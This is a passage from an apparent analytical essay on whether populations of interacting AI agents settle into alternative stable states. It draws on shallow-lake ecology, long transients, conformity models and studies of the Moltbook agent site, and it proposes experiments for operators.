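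*Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns* (Davidson, Sayer and colleagues, 2023) casts doubt on the standard example of alternative stable states, shallow lakes, using data from 902 lakes in Denmark and the United States. In any single year, lakes with similar nutrient levels varied widely in how much algae they contained, which could suggest separate clear and murky states. But in the 99 lakes with enough data to average over several years, nutrients explained 71% of the variation in algae in single years and 84% in five-year averages, and there was no sign of two clusters. In simulated lakes with two stable states, averaging did not improve the fit and made the clusters clearer.

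Davidson and colleagues also report that where nutrient levels stayed high, lakes cleared by removing fish usually turned murky again over five to ten years. In 2001, Scheffer and colleagues had described fish removal as a possible permanent cure. The new analysis suggests that two stable states aren't the general explanation, though a particular lake could still have them. Long-lived fish, buried seeds and phosphorus stored in the sediment can delay a lake's response to changed nutrient levels for a decade or more, and researchers could mistake this delay for stability in a short study.

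### How long is long enough?

Hastings and colleagues define a long transient as a pattern that persists for a long time and then gives way comparatively quickly to another. It can arise where a stable state has recently disappeared, as in the slow passage described earlier. It can also arise when a system passes close to an unstable state, which they call a "crawl-by". An agent population that starts almost exactly at its tipping threshold would show a crawl-by. With a gain of 1.1 at the threshold, a deviation of one percentage point from it takes about 23 updates per agent to grow to ten points.

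Their examples include laboratory beetles that kept an almost constant density for about 15 generations before large swings began. Such a sudden shift needs no change in conditions, so an operator who searches last week's logs for its cause may find nothing. *Long-living transients in ecological models* (Morozov, Feudel and colleagues, 2025) reports that long transients can last hundreds of generations or more.

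Connell and Sousa's standard also sets a minimum wait for agent populations, but what has to be replaced during that wait depends on where the population stores information about its past. In De Marzo and colleagues' group of fifty agents, it takes about 225 random updates on average for every agent to answer again. If agents remember their last five encounters, the wait has to be long enough for every agent to have five new ones. If information about the past may be stored in model weights, the test has to span at least one retraining, however many messages the agents exchange before then.

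### What deployment changes

Deployed agents rarely work under the fixed conditions of these experiments. Some of their decisions don't depend on other agents at all, and this alone can remove a second stable state. Take a population with a conformity of β = 2 and no bias, and suppose that independent decisions split evenly between the two opinions:

| Independent share of decisions | Size of the stable majority |
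|---|---|
| 0% | 98% |
| 20% | 86% |
| 40% | 70% |
| 50% or more | no majority, an even split |

Recovery is slow just above 50%. At 51%, the gain is 0.98, and a remaining majority takes about 35 updates per agent to lose half its lead. An operator could easily conclude that the measure had failed.

Restarts help only if agents answer before they see the others. An agent that restarts after every ten decisions and makes only the first one alone has an independent share of 10%, which is far too low in this example. Agents may also tend to return to an innate opinion, which *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) found to be an important influence in networks of language models. If an agent's new opinion is a weighted average of its innate opinion, with weight r, and its peers' opinions, the gain is 1 − r. Any r above zero then leaves only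 one stable state, although recovery is slow when r is small.

Human correction can work with fewer interventions because, like a group of stubborn agents, it pushes in one direction. In the same population, correcting 16% of decisions towards A is enough to overturn a majority for B, and the corrections can then stop. This assumes that people correct a steady share of decisions and don't rely on the agents' majority. If they start to trust that majority, their corrections become part of the feedback loop.

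Agents usually conform less when they see only some of the others. Suppose each agent sees a fresh random sample of the others and responds to the share in that sample as it would to the share in the whole group. With five visible agents, the gain at an even split falls from 2 to about 1.3, and an independent share of 24% is enough to remove the second state. With one or two visible agents, the gain is below 1 even when the independent share is zero. But if agents always see the same neighbours, local clusters can survive.

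Agents may also see an unrepresentative picture of the population. De Marzo and colleagues note that a minority can inflate its apparent size by posting more. If 30% of agents post twice as often as the rest, they write 46% of the posts.

A new model release can also cause a jump that an observer mistakes for tipping, and during a gradual rollout the population runs on a mix of old and new models. An operator would have to remeasure the curve after each release and compare populations only while they run on the same mix.

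### How a slow loop makes a fast one last

Several loops can act together, and two that are too weak on their own may be strong enough in combination. Suppose agents respond to each other's current opinions with β = 0.8, which allows only one stable state. They also read an archive of old posts and give its balance half as much weight as the current one. Over time, the archive comes to match what agents post, so the effective conformity rises to

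0.8 × (1 + 0.5) = 1.2.

The population now has two stable states, each with a majority of about 83%. A short push wouldn't reveal them, because opinions would return before the archive had changed much.

A slow loop can also take over from a fast one that is already strong. Suppose β = 2, the archive has a fifth of the weight of current opinions, and 1% of the archive's contents are replaced each day. An attack flips the population from A to B. Conformity is strong enough to keep the population at B at first, although the archive still favours A. If the operator clears the list of current opinions at this point, 69% of fresh answers support A and the population returns to A.

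The archive keeps filling with posts that support B, and after about ten weeks it is evenly balanced. If the operator waits much longer, the same reset fails. Eventually 69% of fresh answers support B, and conformity rebuilds the majority. The operator then has to clean the archive as well. Model weights could play the same role if developers retrain on the agents' posts, though they would take longer to change and to repair.

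A slow loop that opposes the fast one can instead make the population jump back and forth, as in the earlier example of a site that promotes minority opinions.

### What studies of Moltbook can and can't show

Moltbook shows how agents behave outside the laboratory, but its conditions changed too often for a simple before-and-after comparison. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers 40 days of activity on the site. Comments peaked at 2.2 million in one day in early February. About a week later, agents were writing almost 149,000 posts a day but fewer than 10,000 comments. In March, the number of posts halved. Zerhoudi and colleagues traced all three changes to new versions of the instructions that agents regularly download from the site, although the changes look like shifts between stable states. Rate limits and new steps in the agents' checklist changed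 behaviour immediately, while general advice such as "upvote good posts" had no visible effect.

A security breach accidentally disturbed the site, taking it offline for about 44 hours, and its operators reset every agent's login. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) treated regular posting times as a sign that an agent ran on its own. Of the agents that posted often enough to classify, 15.3% looked autonomous and 54.8% showed signs of human prompting. After the shutdown, agents with irregular posting times returned first, and 75.4% of those that had looked autonomous never reappeared in the data. The shutdown therefore can't serve as a recovery test, because it changed which agents were in the population.

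A steady average is also not evidence of a second stable state. Li and colleagues found that the average content of posts settled within days and then hardly changed, although individual posts stayed diverse and new phrases kept replacing old ones. The agents' models and starting prompts could produce this steady average even if the agents did not influence each other.

Other measurements suggest that this influence is weak. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 3.3% of interactions were reciprocated and 97.3% of comments received no upvotes. They also found that 92.5% of communities covered every topic in roughly equal proportions. This is hard to reconcile with the finding in *MoltNet* that agents converge on their community's norms and enforce them across communities, unless those norms mostly concern style or format. The studies also differ on whether the agents have lasting memories,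 which affects where a second stable state could be stored.

An experiment on the site could avoid most of these problems. The site's operators could choose new communities at random, seed half of them with a harmless habit for a week, then stop and delete the seeded posts. All the communities would have the same models and instructions. If the habit survived several complete turnovers of the visible posts in the seeded communities and stayed rare in the others, that would be good evidence of two stable states. If it faded, the operators could estimate the gain from its rate of decline.
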